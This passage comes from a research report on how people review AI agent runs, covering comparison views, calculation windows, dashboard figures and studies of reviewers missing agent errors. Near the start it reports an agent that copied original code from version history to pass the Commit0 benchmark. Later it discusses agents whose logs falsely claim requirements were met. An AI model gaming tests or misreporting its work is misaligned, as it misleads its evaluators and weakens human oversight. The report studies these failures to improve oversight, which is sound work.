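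This exposed a flaw in Commit0, a programming test. Commit0 removes most of the code from a software project and the agent has to write it again, but the original code was still in the project's version history. The map showed a cluster of history searches distinctive of the model MiniMax-M2.5. When Zhong and colleagues read those actions, they found that the agent had looked up the original code and copied it.

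After the maintainers fixed the flaw, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models each lost about 12.5 points. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a test of 16 tasks, so those smaller drops may be two tasks each, and some could be due to chance. The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger because the reviewers could see the copying in its runs.

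Zhong and colleagues also measured how soon the suggested order reaches a bad action. On average, it took between 1 and 4 actions in each of three collections, compared with 6, 29 and 91 in random order. They used fixed rules to decide which actions counted as bad, so these figures assume a reviewer would recognise a bad action on sight. Two of the three problems were already known, and the researchers did the reviewing themselves.

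The method needs a suitable comparison group. If every model had copied the code equally often, no area would have turned red for any of them. A fault in a single run may also be too rare to form a cluster. For the refund agents, the map might well show that version 2 tends to refuse without opening the policy. It would probably not show the wrong date, because the agent made no tool call in turn 4 and the payment that followed looks like any other payment.

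### Biases in side-by-side judgement

How a viewer places and labels two runs can influence the verdict. The most direct evidence on agent runs comes from language models acting as judges. Podivilov and colleagues had a judge compare the same runs in both orders. Order shifted the average scores by at most 0.04, far less than the gap of 0.37 to 0.51 between a strong and a weak model. The judge had first received a separate review of each run, which may have made it less sensitive to order.

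Order can matter much more when models compare other material. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), models chose between pairs of texts, and in the median test they decided 40% of the pairs by position alone. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared sound machine-learning research with a version containing a planted flaw. They often chose correctly in only one order, usually the one with the sound version first. Their explanations for these correct choices usually named the flaw, so the choices weren't just lucky guesses.

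*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports a stronger position bias in people than in AI agents when both chose songs from a list. Choosing a song is very different from reviewing a payment, so the bias may not carry over, but a viewer can easily place the runs on random sides. For an important decision, a second reviewer could see them with the sides swapped.

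Knowing which agent produced a run may also affect the verdict. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of runs, one from each model. The judges picked different winners in 23% of the comparisons. In 18% each preferred the run from its own family, and in 5% each preferred the other's. The self-favouring verdicts were most often about how pleasant the agent was to deal with. Both judges still preferred GPT-5.5 overall, so the bias mattered mostly in close cases.

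A developer who hopes that the new version is better might be biased in a similar way. Kovuru and Jannu's design hides the agents' names until the judge has voted, and discards the vote if a name appears anywhere in the text on screen. *GameGo* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also hid the models' names when six experts compared computer games that agents had built. Measuring how much hiding the names helps would require a second group of reviewers who could see them.

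The *GameGo* results also show why a viewer should count ties. In one comparison of two ways to instruct the agent, the experts preferred the first in 49.6% of judgements and the second in 22.3%, and called the rest ties. Without the ties, the first method's share rises to 69%. The 744 judgements came from only six people, so each person's tastes may have affected many votes. Kovuru and Jannu would widen the intervals to allow for this, and would publish no interval if there were too few judges.

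It's unclear whether people judge runs better side by side or one at a time. Single ratings can be very consistent when the criteria are specific. For *LPS-Bench* (2026), two reviewers rated 216 runs separately for safety and agreed on 210. But consistency may take a lot of work. *OSReward* (2026) took about 800 hours to have three people label every run, have two senior reviewers settle disagreements, and recheck the hardest cases. Single ratings by language models also have order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that their scores can shift when the prompt lists the possible scores in a different order. A fair test would have the same reviewers judge the same runs both ways, which none of these studies did.

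The two methods also measure different things. If both versions wrongly pay the refund, a side-by-side comparison gives a tie, although the reviewer should reject both runs. Kovuru and Jannu give judges a separate "both unacceptable" option. It might be safer for reviewers to accept or reject each run before deciding which is better.

Reviewers can't do this for every pair. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three experts compared pairs of plans and programs for testing agents, averaging 68 minutes per case. At that rate, 20 pairs of refund runs would take almost 23 hours. The counts in the table would have to come from the payment records and other automatic checks, and people would read only a few runs.

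## What a calculation window needs to show

When a comparison viewer shows three wrong payments in 20 runs, a person or a program has decided which payments were wrong and counted them. A reviewer who doubts that number, or the word "eligible" in the refund agent's report, needs a calculation window to see how it was produced.

The window should make clear what kind of calculation it is showing. The agent may have run a computation, such as counting the days between two dates, the system may have scored its options as a chess program scores moves, or the dashboard may have computed a figure about the agent, such as its error rate last month. Reasoning text is different from all three, because an agent can write "28 days have passed, so the customer is eligible" when no software has subtracted one date from the other, and the sentence may not match what led to the payment. Formatting the text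 as a formula would wrongly suggest that it records a computation.

### Counting the days

The refund agent counted from delivery in turn 4, although the policy counts from purchase. A window that opened on "eligible" might show this:

| | As the agent worked it out | As the policy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 7 March, the delivery date in the order record (turn 2) | 1 March, the purchase date in the order record (turn 2) |
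| End date | 4 April, the date of the customer's message (turn 1) | 4 April, the date of the customer's message (turn 1) |
| Days between them | 28 | 34 |
| Limit | 30 days, from the refund policy (turn 3) | 30 days, from the refund policy (turn 3) |
| Reason for the start date | None found: the agent assumed that the period starts at delivery | The policy's words "of purchase" (turn 3) |
| Result | Eligible | Not eligible |

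The subtraction is right in both columns, but the agent chose the wrong input. A reviewer who repeated the agent's subtraction would get 28 and approve the refund. In experiments, reviewers have checked an agent's arithmetic and missed its other errors. The window therefore has to show each input, where it came from, the rule that requires it and anything the agent assumed.

Links to sources aren't enough. The delivery date has a good source, so a window that put a green tick beside every sourced input would tick it. Similarly, in the aquarium calculation, a check for sources would have caught the child's price, which the agent had estimated, but not the assumption that the family lived outside Washington State, because the non-resident price was real. It would also help to show what else the agent could have used. The order record holds two dates, and a reviewer who sees both will probably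 ask which one the policy means.

The window could also show whether the choice of start date affects the answer. If the customer had written on 20 March, 13 days after delivery and 19 after purchase, the refund would have been due either way. For the request of 4 April, the answer depends on the start date, so that assumption belongs at the top of the window.

The left-hand column is difficult to build because the agent called no tool in turn 4, so the only trace of its calculation is the reasoning text. A developer could require the agent to use a date calculator and name the fields it passes in, so that the record shows "delivery date" and not just "7 March". Alternatively, the window could ignore the agent's working and compute the answer itself from the order record, as in the right-hand column. Somebody would then have to write the policy as a formula: the request date minus the purchase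 date must not exceed 30 days. But a shop with that formula might do better to run it before the payment and block refunds that fail. The window is more useful for rules that nobody has been able to write so exactly.

### Reviewing a decision step by step

Some AI systems compute a score for each option before they act, and researchers at Oregon State University have spent several years testing how people use these scores. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapts a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the 1970s for training exercises. The Army's method is a group discussion, while AAR/AI guides one person through assessing one agent.

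The method has seven steps. A facilitator explains the rules of the evaluation and then the agent's objectives. In the next four steps, which are repeated for each decision under review, the reviewer says what should happen, watches and describes what did happen, explains why, and judges whether to let the agent make such decisions and what to change. The last step is to draw lessons from the whole session.

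In the first study, 11 students watched an agent play a strategy game built in StarCraft II. They reviewed eight decisions, every third one and the last, in about 50 minutes. For each decision, they gave their own explanation before they saw the agent's scores. This order would suit the refund run. A reviewer who had read the dates and the policy and concluded "too late" would be surprised by the agent's "eligible" and look for the reason. Many of the students said the questions kept their thinking organised, and only one found the method unhelpful. But at about six minutes per decision, the method would be practical for a disputed refund but not for hundreds of routine ones.

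A controlled experiment provides better evidence that the method works. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) gave two groups the same game replay and the same full explanation of the agent's reasoning, but only one group used AAR/AI. That group found more faults and located them more precisely. On average, its members were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. Since both groups had the same information, the benefit came from the procedure, which suggests that a calculation window should give the reviewer questions to work through as well as answers.

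The participants had an easier job than most reviewers, though. Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues (2021) point out in *Why did my AI Agent Lose?* that the earlier studies had people analyse decisions the researchers had selected for their known faults. In practice, a reviewer has to find the decision first. The paper's tool therefore starts with charts of the whole game, where a sudden loss of health or a jump in the predicted chance of winning can suggest which decision to open.

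### What the scores look like

The clearest example of option scores comes from a simpler game, a version of noughts and crosses on a board of 36 squares, in which a player needs four in a row. For each square, the agent estimates the chance that it will eventually win, lose or draw if it plays there. Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues (2025), in *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs*, give the formula:

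Score = P(Win) − P(Loss)

A square with a 70% chance of winning and a 30% chance of losing scores 0.4. So does a square with a 50% chance of winning, a 10% chance of losing and a 40% chance of a draw. Someone who wanted to avoid losing would prefer the second square, but couldn't identify it from the score alone. A window should therefore show the chances of winning and losing as well as the score.

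The window should also show how the agent uses its scores to choose a move. *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that picks squares at random, with a strong preference for high-scoring ones. A reviewer who didn't know this would probably report a bug after seeing the agent choose its second-best square.

Dodge and colleagues built three displays of the same scores. Scores Through-Time adds a column for each of the agent's decisions. Every square has a mark at the height of its score, and the chosen square's mark is in colour. Scores On-the-Board puts a small chart in each square to show how its score changed during the game. Scores Best-to-Worst plots the 36 scores from a single decision in a line from highest to lowest. A steep drop at the start means one move scored well above the rest, and a flat line means the agent scored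 its options about the same.

To test how well people could judge agents with these displays, Dodge and colleagues made five worse versions of one agent by adding noise to its neural network. Ten people then ranked the six agents from best to worst, using a form of AAR/AI. Two got the order exactly right. Of the 60 placements, 31 were wrong, but 23 of those were off by only one rank. The best and worst agents were the easiest to place, with seven people getting each right. Only three people correctly placed either of the middle two. Those two were closely matched, with one beating the other by 526 games to 474, so the errors in placing them are weak evidence against the displays. The study had no group without displays, so we can't tell how much they helped.

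People also differed widely in which display they used. Two spent almost the whole session with Scores Through-Time, which one of them found familiar from sports charts, and another refused to use Scores On-the-Board because it was too busy. A tool that offers only one view will probably frustrate some users.

### When scores mislead

More detailed scores can improve people's understanding of an agent without helping them predict what it will do. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of the game display on 69 people who had no background in AI. The redesigned version showed the exact chances of winning, losing and drawing when the user pointed at a score, and listed the agent's five best moves. Its users averaged 129 for understanding the agent, against 109 for users of the original.

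This result is weaker than it looks. The p-value of 0.049 came from a one-tailed test, and the more usual two-tailed test would give about 0.10. The understanding score also added points for each correct statement about the agent, so participants who wrote more could score higher. The redesign made 13 changes at once, and although participants mentioned the exact percentages and the list of moves most often, that doesn't prove these features made the difference.

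The redesign didn't improve predictions of the agent's next move, and may have made them slightly worse. In one case, 20 of the 34 people with the original display predicted the right square, compared with 8 of the 35 with the redesign. The list of five best moves came from the agent's previous turn, before the opponent moved. The right square wasn't on it, but many people chose from it anyway. A calculation window should label every score with its turn and grey out the score once the situation has changed. For the refund agent, an outdated exchange rate or account balance could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

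An agent can also be confident in its scores and wrong. Tabatabai and colleagues describe a StarCraft game in which the agent gave most of its options a 98% to 99% chance of winning shortly before its position collapsed. One decision later, it gave its best option a 98.7% chance of winning and the next one 0.5%, though the two differed by a single soldier of the weakest type. A reviewer who saw only the chosen move and its 98.7% would have no reason to worry, but the second option makes it obvious that something is wrong with the scoring. The researchers illustrate their tool with an imaginary user and didn't test it on real ones, but the odd scores came from their actual agent.

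This agent also predicts how the game will continue after each option, and reviewers can check those predictions too. For example, a base can only lose health, so a prediction that its health will rise must be wrong. Reviewers can't make this check when an agent gives only a single number for each action. Dodge and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation and found that participants could use the predicted futures to show where the agent was mistaken.

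### Why most language-model agents have no such scores

In the game of Go, software can score any legal move, including one it would never play. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used this to assess 1.3 million moves by professional players. The players' moves improved noticeably only after October 2017, when programs became available that showed their evaluations and planned replies. AlphaGo had beaten a top player in March 2016, but people could see only its moves. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in professionals' training may have contributed, but it suggests that experts can learn a lot from good scores. The researchers note that the "win probability" these programs display isn't quite what the name implies; they use the term because Go players do.

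A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, or unit of text, based on the text so far. If it gave "eligible" a probability of 95% in turn 4, that would mean the word was a likely continuation of the text, not that there was a 95% chance the refund was due. The agent also never listed options with an expected outcome for each. It wrote down one decision and went on to the payment.

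Scores are also easier to learn in games, because every game ends with a result. If nobody audits the refund, the shop never finds out whether paying it was right, so it has no result to train a score on.

A developer could ask the agent how confident it is, but the reply would be more text from the same model, and the window should label it as model output. Counting the refusals over 20 runs would give a real frequency, but it would measure how consistently the agent decides, not how often it is right. Some developers have a separate model score several candidate actions before the agent takes one. If the software used those scores to choose, the window should show them and name the model that produced them.

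A tool can also let reviewers ask questions. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a replay tool that marks the agent's decision points on the play bar and uses a language model to answer questions about them. In the paper's example, an agent keeps chopping wood after its human partner has enough to build a house, and the person asks which phase of its decision tree the agent was in. The language model can look this up because that agent follows explicit rules and the software logs its actions with their times. If someone asked the same tool why the refund agent chose the delivery date, the log would contain no rule to look up. The answer could easily be a plausible guess, so the tool should link each answer to the log entries it used and indicate when there are none.

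### Figures about the agent

A dashboard figure needs a calculation window too, because a percentage on its own leaves out most of what a reader needs. Suppose the shop's dashboard reports "Wrong refunds: 3.1%". Behind that might be:

| Part of the figure | What the window shows |
|---|---|
| Numerator | 22 refunds paid after the 30 days had passed |
| Denominator | 700 refund requests |
| Reporting period | Monday 6 April to Sunday 12 April |
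| Version | Version 1 from Monday to Friday: 10 wrong in 500. Version 2 at the weekend: 12 wrong in 200 |
| Grader | A program that compares each request date with the purchase date |

The 3.1% error rate combines two versions of the agent. Version 1 was wrong 2% of the time and version 2 was wrong 6% of the time, so the new version looks three times as bad, which the combined rate doesn't show. The error rate also depends on the denominator. If the agent paid 350 refunds that week, the same 22 mistakes are 3.1% of requests but 6.3% of payments. Both figures are correct, but a manager who compares one week's share of requests with another week's share of payments will see a change that didn't happen.

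The grader is the program, language model or person that decides whether a run was right or wrong. A grader that checked only whether the payment went through would have counted all 22 wrong refunds as successes. If the shop changes its grader, the error rate can jump even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed, so the window should show when the grader changed.

A long reporting period can hide a serious incident. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions in a week, including 40 in one hour that nobody authorised. Those 40 are 0.04% of the week's actions, which most people would read as close to zero. If the work is spread evenly over the week's 168 hours, the agents take about 595 actions an hour, and the 40 unauthorised actions are about 6.7% of that hour's total.

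Hourly figures are noisier. A single unauthorised action would be 0.17% of the actions in an average hour, four times the weekly figure in the example, and if the dashboard raised an alarm each time, people might soon stop reading it. Fixed hours can also split an incident. If 20 of the 40 unauthorised actions came just before three o'clock and 20 just after, each hour would show about 3.4%. A window that always covers the last 60 minutes avoids this. The dashboard should also show the count, because 40 unauthorised actions are alarming over any period.

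The window also needs to show whether the 40 actions came from one run or from 40. One run suggests that a single agent got out of control, while 40 runs suggest a fault in the instructions or permissions they shared. If runs average 20 actions, the week had 5,000 runs, and the share of runs affected is either 0.02% or 0.8%.

### No failures in 300 runs

A 0% failure rate is probably the easiest figure to misread. If an agent has a failure rate of p and its runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So 300 runs without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%. If the agent handles 10,000 refunds a month, it could still fail on about 100 of them. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

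The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the developer tested 30 different requests ten times each, and the agent handles a given request the same way every time, the 300 runs provide little more information than 30 would, and the upper limit on the failure rate is nearly 10%. Even if the runs are independent, a grader that detects only half of the failures could record none when the true failure rate is as high as about 2%.

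A dashboard could replace "0% failures" with "0 failures in 300 runs; the true rate could be up to 1%". The calculation window would show how many different requests the test included and how often the grader misses a failure, if anyone has measured that. These figures don't apply to requests unlike those in the test. For example, if every test customer received the item on the day of purchase, the agent would pass all 300 runs and still get the real customer's request wrong.

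### An estimate inside the total

Some dashboard figures multiply a count by somebody's guess. Oracle's *The Business Value Dashboard* (2026) presents a display of how much time and money a company's agents save. The formula is:

ROI = number of relevant events × estimated value per event

ROI stands for return on investment. The software counts events, which are uses of the agent by real users, and leaves out test runs. For the estimated value, the agent's author must enter the minutes saved per use and can also enter a dollar amount.

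Oracle gives the example of a company whose agents save an average of 10 minutes per use, with 50,000 uses a month. That comes to 500,000 minutes a month, or 100,000 hours a year. The number of uses is measured, but the 10 minutes is an estimate, so the total is no more reliable than that estimate. If the agents actually save six minutes per use, the total drops to 60,000 hours a year. The people who enter the estimate may also want it to be high, since Oracle recommends using the dashboard in discussions about further investment.

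The formula also counts every use as a success. Oracle plans to add a feature later that separates successful uses from those in which a person had to step in. Suppose one use in five saves nothing and takes an employee 15 minutes to fix. The other 40,000 uses save 400,000 minutes a month, but the fixes take 150,000, so the saving over a year is 50,000 hours, half the advertised figure. The formula would count the refund run in full, even though the shop lost $80 it didn't owe. It also doesn't subtract the cost of running the agents, although a return on investment calculation normally would.

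To its credit, Oracle publishes the formula and calls the values estimates. It encourages companies to correct them from experience, and the dashboard recalculates within five minutes. But somebody can raise the total by 20% by changing 10 minutes to 12, with no change in what the agents do. A calculation window should therefore show the estimate next to the count, along with who entered it, the evidence for it and every earlier value. It should label the 10 minutes as a guess if it was one. If somebody had timed 50 employees doing the task by hand and 50 doing it with the agent, the window could link to the results.

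## Experiments on how well people find agents' errors

Few researchers have tested whether the displays described so far help people catch more of an AI agent's errors, such as wrong refunds, and most of their studies are small. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did some of the most detailed work, in three 12-person studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research interface for an agent that operates a web browser.

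### Reviewing with an ordinary log

Participants in the first study gave the agent three jobs at once, because people often leave agents running while they do something else. The agent had to put a pizza in a restaurant's online cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe website, and work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The interface listed the agent's plan and each of its actions, with summaries and screenshots. Participants could also watch the browser, take it over, or change the plan.

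The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations. In the failed pizza order, the participant trusted a log that didn't match the cart.

These figures measure the person and the agent together, so they aren't simply counts of missed errors. Of the six participants whose agent estimated the child's aquarium price, three noticed the estimate, but none of those three reached the right answer. They needed a better way to correct the agent. A better display might have helped the other three notice the estimate.

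Many participants read only the final answer, or looked further only if it seemed odd. But a saving based on a slightly wrong ticket price looks normal. Errors in the recipe lists were also hard to notice. In most of the wrong lists, the agent hadn't scrolled through the website's appetizer section, and a log of actions doesn't show what the agent failed to do. Participants didn't always check even when they were suspicious. One noticed that the agent wasn't on the official website and said that this defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway.

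Some results were also hard to call right or wrong. One participant got five of the six recipes, noticed that one was missing and thought five was good enough. Aquarium ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this wanted different calculations. The later studies avoided the problem by using questions with a fixed answer, which makes errors countable but leaves out the part of reviewing in which people have to decide what they want.

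### A flowchart, a citation and a checklist

Participants found the log tiring to read, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries and tested them on 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short justification of the answer, with phrases linked to screenshots. The specification display was a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet, followed by the agent's assumptions, for example that somebody buying a museum membership didn't want to bring guests.

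Each participant judged nine finished runs, three with each summary. In each set of three, two answers were wrong and one was right. The published percentages correspond to these counts, with one judgement missing for each display:

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
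| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer most often wrote that they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. The aquarium calculation shows how a process can look reasonable and still lead to a wrong answer. A flowchart of that run would match the reviewer's own plan at every step without showing that one step used an estimated price.

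Comparing the agent's steps with your own plan is a good way to find flaws in the agent's plan, such as a missing step, but a poor way to find mistakes in how the agent carried it out. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether whoever wrote a review had a child, as the task required. Another participant thought the flowchart couldn't reveal errors "unless there is like a step where the overall assumption is incorrect".

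Visible evidence could persuade people in the same way. Four participants justified accepting a wrong answer by pointing to the supporting evidence on screen, and five didn't open every screenshot when a claim had several. A screenshot of the aquarium's price list shows that the agent visited the page, but the agent may still have used the wrong price from it.

The specification display did best, but this study can't show that it was the best design because each display had its own set of tasks. The errors in the specification tasks may have been easier to find. The specification display was also the slowest to use, at almost nine minutes per run, including time spent thinking aloud and writing answers. Participants went back to the full log eight times with it, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display. Two participants complained that the specification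 display felt disconnected from what the agent had done.

It's even harder to choose between the citation display and the flowchart. People rejected more wrong answers with the citation display, but also more right ones. Their d′, which measures how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones, is about 1.0 for the citation display and 1.1 for the flowchart, and one different verdict on a right answer would reverse that order.

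### The same number of errors found, with more confidence

Those summaries were not compared with the original log, which participants ranked as the least pleasant display but the best for checking. The last of the three studies made that comparison with 12 new people. Each judged eight runs, four with the original display and four with a redesign, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per run and could search the web.

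The redesign kept the full log and added a checklist, a list of assumptions, and highlights that linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. A requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent hadn't found the information, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

Participants were right 73% of the time with the original display and 77% with the redesign. With 48 judgements per display, that is 35 against 37. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each kind of judgement imply this breakdown:

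| | Original display | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The redesign didn't help people find more errors. They made two more correct judgements with it, but only because they rejected fewer right answers than with the original display. People who accepted a wrong answer were more confident about it with the redesign.

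The researchers express these differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual values and corrects slightly for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For accepted wrong answers, confidence rose by 1.18 points. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the individual ratings, about 1.35, gives roughly 0.88, and the correction lowers it to the reported 0.85.

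The 95% interval for this effect runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a very large one. The interval is wide because it rests on 11 accepted wrong answers per display. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats these as 22 independent judgements although 12 people made them. Of the nine effects reported, only this one has an interval that excludes zero. If the redesign had made no difference to anything, nine independent comparisons would still produce at least one such interval about 37% of the time.

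The evidence for a time saving is weaker still. For correctly caught errors, g is −0.65, with an interval from −1.54 to 0.12. The interval includes zero, or no saving, although the paper's abstract states that the design reduced the time people spent finding errors.

The confidence ratings are still worrying. With the original display, people were much more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one, so a manager could have found some of the errors by rechecking the answers people had accepted with low confidence. With the redesign, that gap disappeared, so rechecking those answers would not have helped.

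The green ticks may have contributed to this problem. The researchers made the checklists and highlights by hand, based on the agent's account, so if the agent falsely claimed in the log that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a tick. Reviewers then saw the same false claim twice, the second time in a form that looked like an independent check. One participant complained that the ticks made the system seem "100% confident".

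The study therefore tested a checklist that relied on the agent's own account of what it did. A checklist based on the website or the payment service's records might work better. But in a real product, software would have to produce the checklists, and it would add mistakes that the researchers' handmade versions didn't have.

The participants' own checks also missed the harder errors. Nine of the 12 checked calculations and four checked that the screenshots matched the text, both of which are among the easiest things to confirm. Many also searched for the answer themselves, which may have reduced any difference in results between the two displays. Several wanted a less demanding way to check, because they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life.

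### Confidence in a larger sample

A later experiment gives a better estimate of how unreliable reviewers' confidence is. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, the fault was silent: the code broke a requirement but still passed the checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

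Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults (39%). They left the other 43 in the code, and for 34 of these they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the fault and 4.12 when they hadn't. The experiment compared kinds of fault, not kinds of display, so it can't confirm that the Magentic-UI redesign raised confidence. But it had three times as many participants as the Magentic-UI study, and their confidence was almost unrelated to whether the code was right.

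Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked a little better. They rated themselves 4.14 out of 5 on average when they had fixed the silent fault and 3.49 when they hadn't. They also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed it, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair rather than careful checking.

Programming skill seemed to matter more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than people who rarely did.

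Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This may mean that a warning keeps people alert for a few minutes and a single good result relaxes them again. But those 11 tasks came from six people, and participants overall did about as well after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). The finding is tentative and worth testing in a larger experiment.

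Feedback may have helped for longer. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed, and the share of silent faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. The study had no group without feedback, so practice could explain some of the increase. Participants' confidence hardly changed after the feedback, going from 4.17 to 4.09.

### Looking up facts in a trace

The clearest improvements from a new display were on an easier task. *AgentGUI* reports an eight-person test comparing an agent's standard dashboard with a viewer that shows the agent's run as an activity feed, a timeline and a record of the commands it ran. In the runs, the agent had either trained a program to classify medical images or improved the instructions for a model that answers medical questions.

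Participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, such as how long the agent had spent on something or which files it had produced. The average time per question fell from 145 seconds with the old dashboard to 90 seconds with the new viewer, and accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. One participant scored only 50% with the old dashboard, and without that person the old dashboard's average accuracy would have been about 84%. The largest time savings were on questions about output files (74 seconds) and about how the agent had spent its time (59 seconds).

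As in the VibeTrace test, the questions directed people's attention, and this quiz also included guidance on where to find the relevant information. Someone reviewing the refund run could correctly answer "7 March" when asked which date the agent counted from and still approve the refund, because nothing had made them doubt that date.

The trace may not contain the fact a reviewer needs to judge the result. If the agent never looked for the aquarium's resident prices, no viewer can show them in its log. Quick lookup helps developers who already know what they're looking for, but the figures from *AgentGUI* aren't evidence that people get better at catching bad results.

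### Reviewing a long research run

Most of these tasks took minutes, but in *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI tested a display for agents that work alone for an hour or more on a scientific question. The display includes a tree with the research question at its root and one node for each of the agent's turns. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, and the agent's reasons. A reviewer can also arrange the papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings in six ways, including a table, a timeline and a graph, and trace a finding back to the decision that led to it.

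In the main study, 14 researchers each supplied two of their own questions. The agent worked on each for 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items, most of them papers it had found. Each researcher then spent 20 minutes reviewing one run in Atlas and 20 minutes reviewing the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat panel and a document viewer.

Participants rated Atlas higher for understanding what the agent had decided and why, with a median of 6.0 against 3.8 for the ordinary workspace. Their median workload fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a scale of 0 to 20. The ordinary workspace contained the same information, including the directions the agent had ruled out, but participants had trouble finding it in the long transcript. Eight of them used the abandoned branches in Atlas as a list of things to try next. A viewer built only for finding errors might not support this use.

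None of this shows that people found more errors. Suh and colleagues collected ratings instead of counting right and wrong verdicts, and they acknowledge that their study doesn't show better verification. The Magentic-UI redesign also made people more confident without helping them catch more wrong answers. Most participants preferred the full version of AGDebugger, although they described errors equally well without its extra features. Some of the researchers who tried Atlas said the two workspaces were about equally useful for judging whether the findings addressed their question or contradicted each other.

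Six participants went on to use Atlas in their own work for about a week. One of them concluded from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. A reviewer who read only the summary would have missed this error. Most participants stayed in the chat and didn't discover the different arrangements of the results on their own.

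It's also unclear whether a tree of decisions would reveal smaller mistakes. Before building Atlas, the team interviewed 12 people who use agents for research. One had discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. Another had caught a wrong condition in the code that invalidated a whole experiment, but only because an expert could tell that the result was suspicious. Either mistake could be hidden in one node of the tree, even if the node accurately described what the agent was trying to do.

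### Supervising an agent while it works

Reviewing a finished run can be too late, for instance if the agent has already paid a refund. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied different ways of supervising agents that operate a computer for the user. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), the choice of supervision strategy affected people's exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them.

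They give no figures for either effect, but an invented example shows why the two need to be measured separately. Suppose that an agent takes ten problematic actions a week and its user corrects four, leaving six. A new way of supervising it halves the problematic actions to five, and the user still corrects 40% of them, leaving three. The number left uncorrected has halved only because the agent takes fewer problematic actions, but a designer who counted only uncorrected actions might conclude that users had become better at spotting problems. For payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, reducing the number of problematic actions may well be more valuable than helping users spot more of them.

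*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports a similar result from a study of websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms or options selected in advance. Supervision helped because people were cautious and often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the full terms and conditions. In signal detection terms, they seem to have become more willing to reject a run but no better at telling bad runs from good ones. Supervising the agent also made people less aware of the manipulative designs.

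Part of the problem was the layout, which put the agent's written plan on one side of the screen and its live actions on the other. Eight participants described switching back and forth, often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. For a refund agent, it would probably be better to pause before each payment and show the amount, the dates and the rule together, so the supervisor doesn't have to read and watch at the same time.

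### What designers can use, and what nobody has tested

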